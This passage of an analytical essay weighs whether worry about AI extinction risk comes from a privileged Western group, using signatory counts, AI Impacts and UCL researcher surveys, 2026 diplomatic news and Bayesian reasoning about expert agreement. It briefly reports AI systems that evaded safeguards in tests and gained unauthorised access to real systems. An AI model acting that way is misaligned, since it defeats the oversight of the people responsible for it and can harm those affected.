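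The *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, first issued in 2025 and built on Bengio's report, is a research agenda. It sorts the open problems into making trustworthy systems, assessing their risks, and monitoring and controlling them after release. Xue Lan and Ya-Qin Zhang helped plan the conference behind it, with Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark. Researchers who contribute to such an agenda agree that control of AI is worth studying, but they may still think losing control is improbable.

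People who answer the charge of privilege by pointing to the breadth of concern can cite the two documents as good evidence that experts in many countries treat severe AI risk as a proper subject of science. This counts against the view that only a Californian subculture takes the risk seriously. It doesn't show that more people expect a catastrophe, so adding the report's contributors to the signatories of the extinction statement would combine counts of different things.

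### The red-lines deadline

The campaign for red lines on AI called for an international agreement by the end of 2026. Despite its support, there was no agreement by 25 November 2026, and nothing under way seemed likely to produce one in the remaining five weeks.

The Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that on 21 September the leaders of Finland and Norway issued a call for control of the most advanced models, which 22 political leaders endorsed. They asked for mandatory tests before release and for UN members to explore a new institution that would bring governments together when a system crosses set capability thresholds. The endorsers included the leaders of South Africa, Kenya, Singapore, Türkiye, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates, a breadth that scientists' letters rarely achieve, but not those of the United States, China,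 Britain or France. The call is not binding and does not specify the thresholds.

Donald Trump rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI when he addressed the UN General Assembly, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). Seven companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, took part in a further declaration in Paris on 9 November. They committed to disclosing known risks and providing ways to interrupt their models, but Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French presidency announced no timetable or sanctions.

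Autonomous weapons are one of the campaign's examples of a possible red line, and states have discussed them for more than a decade. At talks in Geneva on 21 November, they agreed to continue for two more years but did not commit to binding rules. "Technology is moving faster than diplomacy," Brazil's ambassador said in the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). On 24 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres was still asking countries to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reports. On 25 November, a UN committee approved a draft on the UN's role in discussions of non-military AI by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. The United States and the European Union had both objected, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance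 draft after divided vote* (2026).

The three hundred prominent signatories, including eleven former heads of state and ministers, asked for one thing by a deadline and have so far not obtained it. This weakens the version of the charge about voice, because critics often describe people who warn of catastrophe as a group that sets the world's agenda. The missed deadline is little evidence of whether the signatories' fears are justified.

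### A count of the first fifty names

Counts of "non-Western" or "outside industry" signatories depend on decisions that writers seldom explain. A count of the first fifty names on the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* as it stood in January 2026, from Hinton to Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, shows how much these decisions matter. Here, the West means North America, Australia, New Zealand and Europe except Russia.

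Seven of the fifty work outside the West, going by the country of the institution each person gives. Ya-Qin Zhang, Zeng Yi, Xianyuan Zhan and Jianyi Zhang are at universities or institutes in mainland China. The others are Alvin Wang Graylin, who ran HTC's business in China, Albert Efimov of the Russian Association of Artificial Intelligence, and Audrey Tang.

The seven make up 14 per cent of the fifty names, but all of them are in the first twenty-five, and five are consecutive, from fifteenth to nineteenth. The list is not alphabetical, so somebody chose the order, presumably to show that concern was international. A reader who looks only at the top of the list will therefore overestimate how international it is, and the fifty names can't be assumed to represent the whole list.

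The signatories can also be sorted by country of training, using public biographies because the list gives no degrees. Ya-Qin Zhang took his doctorate at George Washington University and Zhan took his at Purdue, both in the United States, and Graylin studied at the University of Washington and MIT. Sorting by highest degree leaves at most four of the seven, and Tang, who left school at fourteen, has no degree. Sorting by first degree brings back Zhang and Zhan, who began their studies in China. It also adds several people who work in America, such as Dawn Song of Berkeley, who graduated from Tsinghua; Diyi Yang of Stanford, who first studied in Shanghai; and James Manyika of Google, who first studied at the University of Zimbabwe.

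Of the fifty signatories, 21 list a post at a technology company, nearly always one that develops AI. Another 22 list only a university or research institute, and 7 list something else, such as a parliament or a think tank. Counted this way, 29 signatories (58%) are outside industry.

Counting past and advisory posts changes that. Hinton had left Google earlier in the month the statement appeared, and Bill Gates co-founded Microsoft. The red-lines list describes Ya-Qin Zhang as a former president of Baidu, Peter Norvig as a director at Google as well as a Stanford fellow, and Hendrycks as an adviser to xAI and Scale AI. With these five included, at least 26 of the fifty have or have had a tie to a technology company, and people without one become a minority.

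| Coding rule | Signatories out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Works at an institution outside the West | 7 |
| Works outside the West and took the highest degree there, or has none | at most 4 |
| Works outside the West or took a first degree there | at least 10 |
| Gives no company post | 29 |
| Has no known company tie, past or present | at most 24 |
| Works and trained outside the West, with no known company tie | at most 4 |

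Which row matters depends on the version of the charge. The interest version concerns money, so the signatories' employers matter and their nationalities don't. For the origin version, critics who think a person's present standing produces the fear should look at where signatories work, while those who think an American graduate school produces it should look at where they studied. Ya-Qin Zhang is a professor in Beijing who trained as an engineer in the United States and used to be a technology executive. Whether he counts for or against the reply depends on which of these facts the critic considers decisive.

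The reply's second premise is that many people outside the accused group share the concern. The signatures support this well if the group is people who work for AI companies, because dozens of signatories do not. They support it much less if the group is people shaped by Western institutions or technology companies, because at most four people in the sample fall outside it.

### Academics with and without company posts

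Of the three kinds of evidence, concern among academics is the most plentiful. Many computer science professors who signed the extinction statement listed only a university as their affiliation. They include Stuart Russell at Berkeley, Moshe Vardi at Rice, Bart Selman at Cornell, Michael Wellman at Michigan, Edith Elkind and Philip Torr at Oxford, and Alice Oh at KAIST. Andrew Barto, a retired professor in Massachusetts who co-wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, also signed. Other signatories include philosophers such as David Chalmers and Peter Singer, as well as physicists, lawyers and climate scientists. A retired professor like Barto has no obvious reason to want investors to think that OpenAI's next model is dangerously powerful.

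Some academics on the list also work for AI companies. Samuel Bowman lists New York University and Anthropic, Roger Grosse lists the University of Toronto and Anthropic, and Elad Hazan lists Princeton and Google DeepMind. A count of professors based only on first affiliations would miss these company jobs. The list also omits at least one company job, so signatories who give only a university may work for a company too. Shai Shalev-Shwartz appears only as a professor at the Hebrew University, although he is also chief technology officer of Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems. The omission is probably innocent, since Mobileye has little to gain from fear of superintelligence.

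In China, too, some signatories hold both academic and company posts. Tang Jie is a professor of computer science at Tsinghua who founded Zhipu, now called Z.ai, which makes the GLM models. The red-lines list names him as Jie Tang and describes him only as the founder, and the company also signed. He could be counted under industry or academia, depending on the method. Chinese signatories with no company post on any of the lists include Zeng Yi, Xue Lan, Jianyi Zhang and Liang Zheng, who is vice dean of Xue's institute.

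Testimony from people with ties to a company can still be valuable. Bowman can see how unreleased models behave, which most professors can't, so he is better informed as well as less independent. Employees also sometimes sign statements that don't suit their employers. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jason Clinton, who runs information security at Anthropic, both signed the call for enforceable red lines, as did dozens of staff at Google and its DeepMind laboratory. Meta's leaders did not sign the extinction statement, though their rivals did. If talk of extinction were simply good business, one would expect Meta's leaders to have signed too.

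None of this answers the version of the charge that concerns commercial interests. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington who counts some of the signatories among his mentors and friends, makes that case carefully in the science magazine Undark. He accepts that most of them are sincerely worried, but argues that firms benefit from the worry. A distant threat costs them little, he writes, since the likely response is white papers, workshops and donations to sympathetic laboratories, whereas reducing bias, job losses and energy use would cost them a great deal. Talk of extinction also advertises the product, and Calo calls doomsaying "great marketing." Academics who sign alongside chief executives make that advertisement more respectable, whether they mean to or not. Adding more independent professors to the list would therefore not answer Calo's argument, and might strengthen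 it.

### Academics who reject the extinction framing

Calo is himself an academic outside industry. The philosopher Seth Lazar, Arvind Narayanan, who studies the effects of AI on society, and Jeremy Howard of fast.ai also criticized the extinction statement, in a reply published the day it appeared. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, they accept that recent progress may have raised the chance that some future system goes rogue and kills everyone. But they deny that preventing this should be a global priority, a term they reserve for problems that are both very important and urgent.

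Some critics of the statement say the phrase "risk of extinction from AI" suggests a machine acting on its own. They argue that a careless or malicious person will be able to do such damage with an AI system's help long before any system can do it unaided. Historically, they say, technology's greatest dangers have come from people who used it to gather wealth and power, and the industry leaders who signed are in the best position to do that. They also argue that the rules these leaders propose against rogue AI would entrench them further.

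The authors believe that most signatories expect runaway AI to be some way off and to require an unforeseeable scientific advance. If so, harms that AI already does, such as deepening inequality and strengthening unscrupulous governments and firms, deserve more weight because people can reduce them now. They ask why anyone should trust a society to handle future systems if it will not do the hard work on present ones. They want institutions that lower existing risks and can also deal with new ones, and a bigger role for groups missing from what they call "this AI power list". They also ask whether a democratic majority anywhere wants such systems built, a question the statement leaves out. Two years later, the superintelligence statement called for public consent as a condition for building them.

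Two of their points have held up well. They emphasized people who misuse AI, as the dialogues' London statement later did in 2026. Their objection that industry leaders sign warnings while continuing to build AI is stronger now that those leaders' systems are far more capable.

The argument from timing is less secure. The extinction statement gives no date, so the authors had to guess what the signatories believed about timing. A distant danger can also be urgent if preparing for it takes long enough, which is the usual argument for acting early on climate change. Recent events also cast doubt on the authors' estimate of how distant the danger is, and on Calo's claim that there was "no obvious path" from the models of 2023 to systems that get around efforts to contain them. The Hindustan Times reports that the 22 leaders who called for controls in September 2026 cited AI systems that had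 recently evaded safeguards during tests and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. These incidents are far from extinction, but they are real examples of the threat rather than hypothetical ones.

Lazar, Narayanan and Calo hold the same kind of university post as many signatories of the extinction statement and know many of the same facts, yet they rank the danger differently. Their dissent also bears on the argument that broad support answers the charge of privilege, because working outside industry evidently doesn't lead people to one view of the danger. The lists can't show how many academics agree with these three, because people who reject a statement don't sign it.

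## What surveys of researchers show about those who did not sign

A list of signatories doesn't show what share of researchers agree with the extinction statement, because nobody can say how many saw it, how many declined to sign, or how many would have signed if asked. Three hundred names could be nearly everyone the organisers approached or a tiny fraction of the field, and the total grows when organisers send more emails, even if nobody changes their mind. People running a survey first choose a population, such as everyone who published at certain conferences in a given year. They put the same question to all of them or to a random sample, and report what share gave each answer, including the sceptics.

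Surveys also allow the comparison that the origin version of the privilege charge needs, between Western researchers and those who grew up elsewhere.

### The 2023 survey and where its respondents studied

The fullest evidence comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), a survey led by Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. In October 2023 her team emailed researchers who had published in 2022 at six leading AI conferences and journals. They reached 18,459 working addresses and received 2,778 responses, a rate of 15 per cent. Each respondent was offered $50 for the questionnaire, which took about 15 minutes.

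Each respondent was to receive one of three questions about extinction, chosen at random. In the basic version, the question was how likely AI was to lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

| What causes the outcome | Answers | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, at any time | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% |
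| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 19.4% | 10% |

The means are well above the medians because a minority gave very high figures. Depending on the version, between 41 and 51 per cent of respondents put the chance at 10 per cent or more.

The last row of the table is odd because people asked about extinction through loss of control gave higher figures than people asked about extinction from AI by any route. Losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction, so it can't be the more probable of the two. Different people answered each version, so no one contradicted themselves, but naming a mechanism seems to have made extinction feel more likely. The answers are best read as rough impressions of the risk rather than calculations.

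Grace and colleagues also asked respondents to suppose that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to assign probabilities totalling 100 per cent to five outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The table shows the median answers beside those to the extinction question.

| Group | Extinction or disempowerment | "Extremely good" | "Extremely bad" |
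|---|---|---|---|
| Undergraduate study in Asia | 10% | 15% | 5% |
| Undergraduate study in North America | 5% | 10% | 5% |
| Works in academia | 5% | 10% | 5% |
| Works in industry | 5% | 12.75% | 5% |
| Has thought a lot about the issue | 9% | 15% | 5% |
| Has thought little about it | 5% | 10% | 5% |

Researchers who had studied in Europe also gave a median estimate of 5 per cent for the chance of extinction. The median for those educated in Asia was therefore twice that of the groups educated in the West, the opposite of what the origin version of the charge predicts.

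"Asia" here means where respondents took their first degree, not where they work. Someone who graduated from Tsinghua University and now works for Google in California is in the Asian group. A critic could therefore still argue that many of these respondents picked up the worry at American graduate schools or from Californian employers. The group also includes people from India, South Korea, Japan and other countries, so its median does not describe Chinese researchers alone.

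The gap may also be smaller than it looks. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, and nearly half of all respondents gave 10 per cent or more, so a small shift in answers could move the median from 5 to 10. If 45 per cent of one group and 52 per cent of another chose 10 or above, their medians could differ by a factor of two even though their opinions were similar. Grace and colleagues don't report the size of each regional group for this question, or a test of whether the difference could be due to chance. It is safer to conclude that researchers educated in Asia were at least as worried as the others than that they were twice as worried.

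Even the weaker conclusion is evidence against the version of the privilege charge based on origin, at least where that version predicts less concern outside the West. But everyone in the survey had published at one of the most competitive venues in the field, so Stephen Cave's explanation based on status could still hold, as it could for the Chinese signatories.

The survey partly supports Pamela McCorduck's observation that very few women wrote about AI with the same alarm. Women generally expected less extreme outcomes than men, both good and bad. Fear of losing status would not obviously explain why men were also more inclined to expect extremely good outcomes. Only about one in ten respondents was a woman, so the results for women come from far fewer people than the headline figures do.

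### Why the Asian group was also more hopeful

The Asian group gave a higher probability of extinction but, perhaps surprisingly, also gave more weight to extremely good outcomes, 15 per cent against 10.

Hope and fear about AI often go together, however. Across the survey, 64 per cent of respondents gave some chance to both the extremely good and the extremely bad outcome. Respondents who had thought a lot about the issue, like the Asian group, gave higher median estimates for both extinction and extremely good outcomes. Someone who expects AI to become immensely powerful has reason to consider both extremes more likely than someone who expects it to remain a useful office tool. Researchers educated in Asia did expect AI to outperform people at every task sooner, with a forecast 11 years earlier than everyone else's.

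That explains the pattern only in part. When asked to divide 100 per cent among five outcomes, the Asian group gave "extremely bad" a median of 5 per cent, the same as the others, so its extra pessimism appears only on the first question. This could be because respondents had to assume that very capable AI will exist when answering the second question, but not the first. People who think such AI is more likely to arrive will give a higher answer to the first question even if they agree with everyone else about how dangerous it would be. But this can't fully explain the results, because doubt about whether such AI will arrive should make the answer to the first question lower than the 5 per cent given on the second, and it was 10 per cent. Some of the difference is probably due to wording, since having to share out a fixed total among five outcomes may hold down the figure for each.

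### The survey of December 2024

AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, describes the results. The team wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 responses (about 10 per cent) and analysed 1,580 of them. The median answer to the basic extinction question had doubled to 10 per cent, and the mean was 18.3 per cent. Across the three versions of the question, 51 per cent of respondents gave a probability of at least 10 per cent, and 26 per cent gave at least 25 per cent.

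This doubling calls for the same caution as the gap between Asia and the West. The mean for the basic question rose by only about two points in the same period, so a modest shift in opinion seems to have pushed the median past a point where it jumps. Portfolio gives no breakdown by region, so the finding about researchers educated in Asia rests on the 2023 survey alone.

Respondents were divided over which pace of AI progress would make them most hopeful, with 34 per cent choosing a faster one and 34 per cent a slower one, though 72 per cent wanted more research on safety. The people who signed the superintelligence statement, which calls for a prohibition, therefore probably do not represent the field's views on policy, even if many colleagues share some of their fear.

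Newer surveys are much smaller. The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk that AI would cause extinction or a comparable loss of control before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors at Chalmers University in Gothenburg put the risk at 60 to 80 per cent. Others thought the risk was low and the evidence very weak, and a third group said nobody knew enough to give a number. The respondents live in one wealthy region and have broadly similar positions in society, but they differ from one another far more than the Asian and Western medians do.

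The technology news site Cybernews polled 103 published AI researchers online between 1 and 9 October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 30 per cent of respondents found it very plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and a further third found it somewhat plausible. An online poll this small could easily be off by a wide margin. It is useful mainly because the larger surveys predate the AI security incidents of 2026.

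*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports on a late-2025 survey of 272 experts from several countries. The survey used the Delphi method, in which participants answer in rounds and usually see the group's earlier answers before replying again. The experts judged that 18 of 24 AI risks each had more than a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if nothing special is done. "Catastrophic" here could mean a million deaths or only $100 billion in losses, an amount that a bad enough run of cybercrime might cause, so the finding is less alarming than it may sound beside the AI Impacts figures. Even with practical precautions, five risks stayed above 10 per cent. These included weapons and cyberattacks, but also inequality and unemployment, the kind of harm that critics accuse people worried about catastrophe of neglecting.

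### Three per cent and five per cent

Critics of the extinction statements can cite *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a survey that a team at University College London ran in June and July 2024. The team emailed 99,516 people with papers in an online archive and analysed 4,260 completed questionnaires. They asked an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and sorted 3,718 written answers by hand into 51 categories. Only 3.4 per cent of the answers were about existential risk. The most common concerns were malicious use (10.6 per cent), misuse through error or poor judgement (9.9 per cent), misinformation (8.8 per cent) and jobs (7.1 per cent).

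Karanam, the team member who did most of the sorting, reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that about the same share of researchers named existential risk in universities and in industry. Grace and colleagues likewise found equal medians in the two sectors. Neither result suggests that working in industry makes a researcher more afraid. If anything, company researchers in the London survey were more likely than others to say that the public worries too much about AI's risks. This makes it harder to argue that companies instil the worry in their staff, but it does not refute the interest version of the charge, which is about who gains from the worry rather than who feels it.

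The figures of 3 per cent and a median of 5 per cent are compatible because they measure different things. The first is the share of people who put existential risk at the top of their worries, and the second is the probability that the middle respondent gave it. A researcher who thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that AI will one day wipe out humanity may well worry most about misinformation if she sees faked videos influence an election this year. If every respondent in a survey held her views, the first figure would be zero and the second would still be 5 per cent.

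The same pattern appears within the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, so a difference in samples can't be the only cause. About half of the respondents gave extinction or disempowerment at least a 10 per cent chance. But only 46 per cent thought a very powerful AI with the wrong goals deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 83 per cent for the spread of false information.

The blogger thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, doesn't find this coherent. He writes that if he thought there was a 10 per cent chance of human extinction from AI, he would have "extreme" concern about it, and that he does. By simple multiplication, a 5 per cent chance of extinction is equivalent to losing about 400 million people, which outweighs nearly any other harm on the list. Respondents who put misinformation first may, as people commonly do, be giving more weight to how near and certain a harm is than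 to its size. They may also not mean their 5 per cent as literally as he means his 10. In either case, we can't conclude from the 3 per cent that researchers consider the danger negligible, or from the 5 per cent that it occupies their thoughts.

The 3.4 per cent figure also depends on how the coders defined their categories. Another 4.0 per cent of answers concerned "alignment and control", meaning whether AI will follow human values and stay under human control, and 1.0 per cent concerned disempowerment. An answer could receive up to three codes, so these three groups may overlap, and at most 8.4 per cent of answers fell into any of them. Malicious use, the largest category, could also include fear of mass death from an engineered virus, which is an AI catastrophe in the broad sense but not the takeover that critics had in mind. As Karanam points out, respondents seldom specified what misuse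 they feared, so the number who were worried about such a catastrophe is unknown.

These answers give mixed support to the priority version of the privilege charge. Most researchers put some other harm ahead of extinction. But only 4.5 per cent named bias, the harm at the centre of Kate Crawford's article, and only 3.8 per cent named inequality. Both shares are barely larger than the share for existential risk. Women named bias twice as often as men (8 per cent against 4), as one would expect if people notice the harms most likely to affect them. Since 81 per cent of respondents were men, bias would probably have ranked higher in a field with more women.

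Respondents were also divided in their views of the technology. Just over half thought that artificial general intelligence was inevitable, and about 5 per cent of these named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, against 1 per cent of those who disagreed. A critic could reply that the belief in inevitability itself comes from a certain social world. Still, this worry varied with what people expected of the technology and not with whether they worked for a company.

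O'Donovan and colleagues received responses from 92 countries, more than any other survey discussed here. A quarter of respondents worked in the United States, 11 per cent in Britain and 8 per cent in China. They compared respondents' worries by gender, employer and several attitudes, but not by country. Of the 714 respondents in poor and middle-income countries, 60 per cent were in China or India, leaving fewer than 300 in all the others combined. If those respondents named existential risk at the same rate as the whole sample, about ten of them would have done so, too few to support conclusions about Africa or Latin America. The questionnaire was also available only in English.

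### Disputes over framing, self-selection and funding

The two teams criticise each other's methods. O'Donovan and colleagues object that Grace's team treats researchers as having special knowledge of the future. They also think that asking for a probability of extinction leaves no room for other ways of framing the danger, and hides the uncertainty and range of opinion in the field.

In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace replies that four differently worded questions about extinction-like outcomes all produced medians of at least 5 per cent. Half of the respondents were asked about everyday risks such as misinformation and inequality before they saw any mention of extinction. She accepts that the numbers are not reliable forecasts, but argues that they disprove the common claim that nobody who works in AI is worried. Since policy has to rest on some guess about the future, she prefers the guesses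 of many informed people to the unspoken guesses of whoever is in charge.

This answers the complaint about wording well, but it is a weaker answer to the deeper problem that all four questions asked for a percentage, and people are poor at expressing small chances that way. Grace and colleagues themselves cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude, depending on how the question was asked. Estimates fell sharply when people first saw the odds of some rare events. Grace's team suggests that their own respondents' training would make them somewhat less prone to this effect, which is plausible but untested. The survey's forecasts about technology also varied with wording. Respondents expected machines to outdo people at all tasks around 2047 but to be able to take over all occupations only in 2116. *Artificial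 General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, cites this gap as evidence of how much framing can change experts' answers.

The wording of an open question also affects the answers, since people asked for "one thing" name only their first worry. Neither survey collected both a main worry and a probability from the same people, which would have shown directly how the two are related.

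The other main dispute is about self-selection. If worried people are more likely to answer, the results will exaggerate the worry. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) shows how large the effect can be. People who had chosen to attend a Harvard event on the subject answered a question adapted from Grace's. Their mean answer was 50.5 per cent, against 16.2 per cent among the researchers she surveyed, though the wording and date differed slightly.

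Grace's team tried to keep worried researchers from being overrepresented. Their invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and they paid participants so that people with no particular interest in it would take part. About 95 per cent of those who began the survey finished it, so few can have quit over the questions about extinction. The strongest evidence is that people who said they had hardly thought about the social impact of AI, and so had little reason to join out of fear, also gave a median of 5 per cent. AI Impacts adds that graduates of American universities, who should be more likely to recognise the group's name, did not give higher figures than the rest.

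These checks make it unlikely that a handful of activists produced the result, but they don't show what the other 85 per cent thought. The team looked up a sample of people who had not replied and found that researchers in industry were 61 per cent as likely to respond as average, highly cited researchers 69 per cent and people in Asia 84 per cent. Since respondents educated in Asia gave higher figures, AI Impacts infers that a more balanced sample would have shown slightly more concern. The shortage of industry researchers matters more for the privilege charge, because they include the people whom critics most often accuse. The paper on the 2024 survey says that staff at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented there too, because those companies now publish less.

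A few of the people in the 2023 survey had signed public warnings. Yoshua Bengio, Xianyuan Zhan, Benjamin Rosman and Bart Selman are among the respondents who agreed to have their names printed. But a few signatories hardly affect the median in a sample of 2,778.

The London team had more trouble with non-response. They offered no payment and report a response rate of 7.6 per cent, but that counts everyone who started the survey. They analysed 4,260 questionnaires, about 4 per cent of the number of people they emailed, which is the figure AI Impacts uses. The comparable figure for AI Impacts' own 2024 survey is about 8 per cent, which is still higher, but by a smaller margin than its 15 per cent in 2023 suggests. O'Donovan and colleagues acknowledge that people who answer such surveys are unlikely to be typical. They did not compare respondents with non-respondents, so nobody knows which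 way their sample is biased.

The last concern is funding. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has supported much of the work on AI risk, paid for the 2023 survey, and O'Donovan and colleagues point out that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk. AI Impacts replies that such surveys are easy to fund, so it has little reason to please anyone. It also says that much of the money goes to respondents to reduce bias, and that it would be strange to spend $100,000 on that and then introduce bias to please the donor. This addresses the suspicion of dishonesty, but a funder can still influence which questions researchers ask year after year without influencing the answers. The London team also has commitments, since it argues that policymakers should attend to present harms rather than speculate about future ones. Each team's question produced a number that suits its outlook, which is a reason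 to read the two together.

### Chinese students and familiarity with the arguments

Neither survey isolates opinion in China. A 2024 survey of 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities, two of the country's most selective, found that they ranked AI lowest among the existential threats listed. Several of the leading Chinese signatories of the International Dialogues on AI Safety teach at Tsinghua, so their alarm evidently has not become the common view on their campus. But a threat can rank last and still be serious, which is the same limitation as with the question about the main worry, and students are not AI researchers. Their answers therefore don't contradict the higher median among Asian-educated authors, but they do count against using the signatures of a few eminent professors as evidence of what educated people in China think.

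Zeng Yi, one of those signatories, and Kang Sun surveyed opinion in China on strong AI, roughly AI with general abilities like a person's. They mainly asked whether such systems can be built and whether they should be. Someone can answer yes to both and still think the danger is considerable, as many of Grace's respondents appear to do, so support for building strong AI doesn't show that someone is indifferent to its risks.

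In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts about their familiarity with the main concepts of AI safety. Only 21 per cent had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems will seek resources whatever their goals. Yet 78 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The experts least concerned about these risks were also the least familiar with the concepts.

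Grace and colleagues found that respondents who had thought more about the subject gave higher figures. The arguments may persuade people who study them, which would support the reply from breadth because the worry would come from reasons rather than status. But Grace and colleagues also raise the possibility that people who are already worried read more about the subject. A survey taken at a single moment can't show which explanation is right.

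Grace's team gave some respondents a summary of Stuart Russell's warning that an advanced AI may deliver exactly what people ask for rather than what they want. About 54 per cent called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, but respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI. Respondents were also sceptical about one step in the usual argument that AI could take over. Of eleven traits that some AI systems might have by 2043, the median respondent considered only one, taking actions to attain power, less likely than not.

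## Whether the concern arose independently or spread from Western circles

Surveys and signatures show what researchers think but not how they came to think it. They therefore can't settle whether scientists in Beijing identified the danger on their own or, as the diffusion rejoinder suggests, got the idea from Berkeley.

### What a second opinion adds

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asks how far a layperson should trust a view because many experts share it. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Someone who already knows the guru's opinion learns nothing more from his followers' agreement, even if there are thousands of them and the guru is usually right. Likewise, hearing a rumour from a fourth neighbour shouldn't make it more believable if all four heard it from the same person.

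Goldman proves the point with Bayes's rule, which shows how to revise a probability in the light of new evidence. How much one expert's belief should move a listener depends on the chance that she would hold it if it were true, divided by the chance that she would hold it if it were false. When a second expert agrees with her, the listener multiplies this ratio by the chance that he would agree when she is right, divided by the chance that he would agree when she is wrong. A blind follower agrees in both cases, so his ratio is one and the listener's belief stays where it was. The ratio is also one for somebody who follows her only 80 per cent of the time, whether she is right or wrong. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector".

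In an invented example, a listener thinks a claim is equally likely to be true or false. The first expert has an 80 per cent chance of believing it if it is true and a 20 per cent chance if it is false, so learning that she believes it raises the listener's confidence to 80 per cent. A non-discriminating reflector, who would agree with her whether she was right or wrong, leaves it there. A colleague who agrees with her 90 per cent of the time when she is right and 60 per cent of the time when she is wrong raises it to 86 per cent. An equally reliable expert who reaches the same view independently raises it to 94 per cent.

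A colleague's agreement with an expert counts for something even if he got the idea from her. Goldman allows that he can hear her reasons, look for objections she never considered, and agree only after answering them. Critics who think a Chinese scientist merely copied his opinion therefore need to show more than that he first met the worry in an English-language book. They also need to show that he would have agreed just as readily if the argument had been bad.

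Goldman thinks scientists criticise one another enough for a layperson to presume some independence among them. But he also points out that two people in the same field often owe their opinions to the same third expert, even if they have never influenced each other. A bias may also run through a whole discipline, for example because its members compete for funds by exaggerating the strength of their evidence, and outsiders will find this hard to detect.

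*When experts disagree* (2006), a reply to Goldman in the journal Episteme, argues that his principle about followers does not hold in general and that his proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. Exceptions arise because people often choose whom to follow. If a careful person picks one guru out of ten because his past predictions came true, her choice is some evidence that he is reliable, even if she then repeats him word for word. Andrew Yao could have sided with eminent researchers who dismiss the danger, but he founded the dialogues with Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and his choice may likewise be some evidence that they are reliable.

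### How many opinions 32 signatures are worth

Statisticians have a formula for how much shared influence reduces the value of a crowd. Suppose *n* people estimate the same quantity, their errors are typically the same size, and the correlation between any two of their opinions is *r*. Their average is then as accurate as the average of this many fully independent people:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) r)

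The formula for the effective number gives the size of the independent group whose average would have the same variance as the average of the correlated estimates. If one person's estimate has a variance of *v*, the average of *n* independent estimates has a variance of *v*/*n*. A correlation of *r* between estimates multiplies that variance by 1 + (*n* − 1)*r*, because shared mistakes don't cancel out.

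IDAIS published 32 names under its Shanghai statement. If the correlation between the signatories' opinions were 0.3, the 32 would be equivalent to 32 / (1 + 31 × 0.3), or about 3, independent people. The table gives the equivalent number for other correlations and for a list twice as long.

| Correlation between opinions | 32 signatories | 64 signatories | Limit for any number |
|---|---|---|---|
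| 0 | 32 | 64 | none |
| 0.1 | 7.8 | 8.8 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 3.1 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

If signatories' errors have a correlation of 0.3, doubling the list with another 32 people from the same circle adds the equivalent of about a tenth of an independent opinion. Adding one equally able person from outside the circle, whose errors are unrelated to theirs, adds a full independent opinion. A campaigner who wants to persuade sceptics would therefore do better to find one worried researcher with no links to the network than to double the list.

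These figures are only illustrations, because nobody has measured the correlation among the signatories. It would be hard to measure because the relevant correlation is between their errors, which agreement alone doesn't reveal. Two astronomers, for example, can agree on the distance to the moon because each measured it correctly and independently. The formula also assumes that every pair is equally correlated, but two colleagues at Tsinghua probably have more in common than either has with a professor in Montreal.

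### Three explanations of a broad list

Bayes's rule can also show which explanations of the concern a broad list of signatories makes less likely. Suppose, for illustration, that a reader starts out finding three hypotheses equally likely. The first is that concern follows evidence, so people who understand AI tend to become worried wherever they live. The second is that concern stays within a privileged group of Western technologists. The third is that concern spreads through elite networks whether or not the evidence supports it. The reader then sees a list with many names from outside the privileged group and judges how probable such a list would be under each hypothesis.

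| Hypothesis | Probability before | Probability of a broad list | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concern follows evidence | 33% | 0.8 | 48.5% |
| Concern stays within a privileged group | 33% | 0.05 | 3% |
| Concern spreads through elite networks | 33% | 0.8 | 48.5% |

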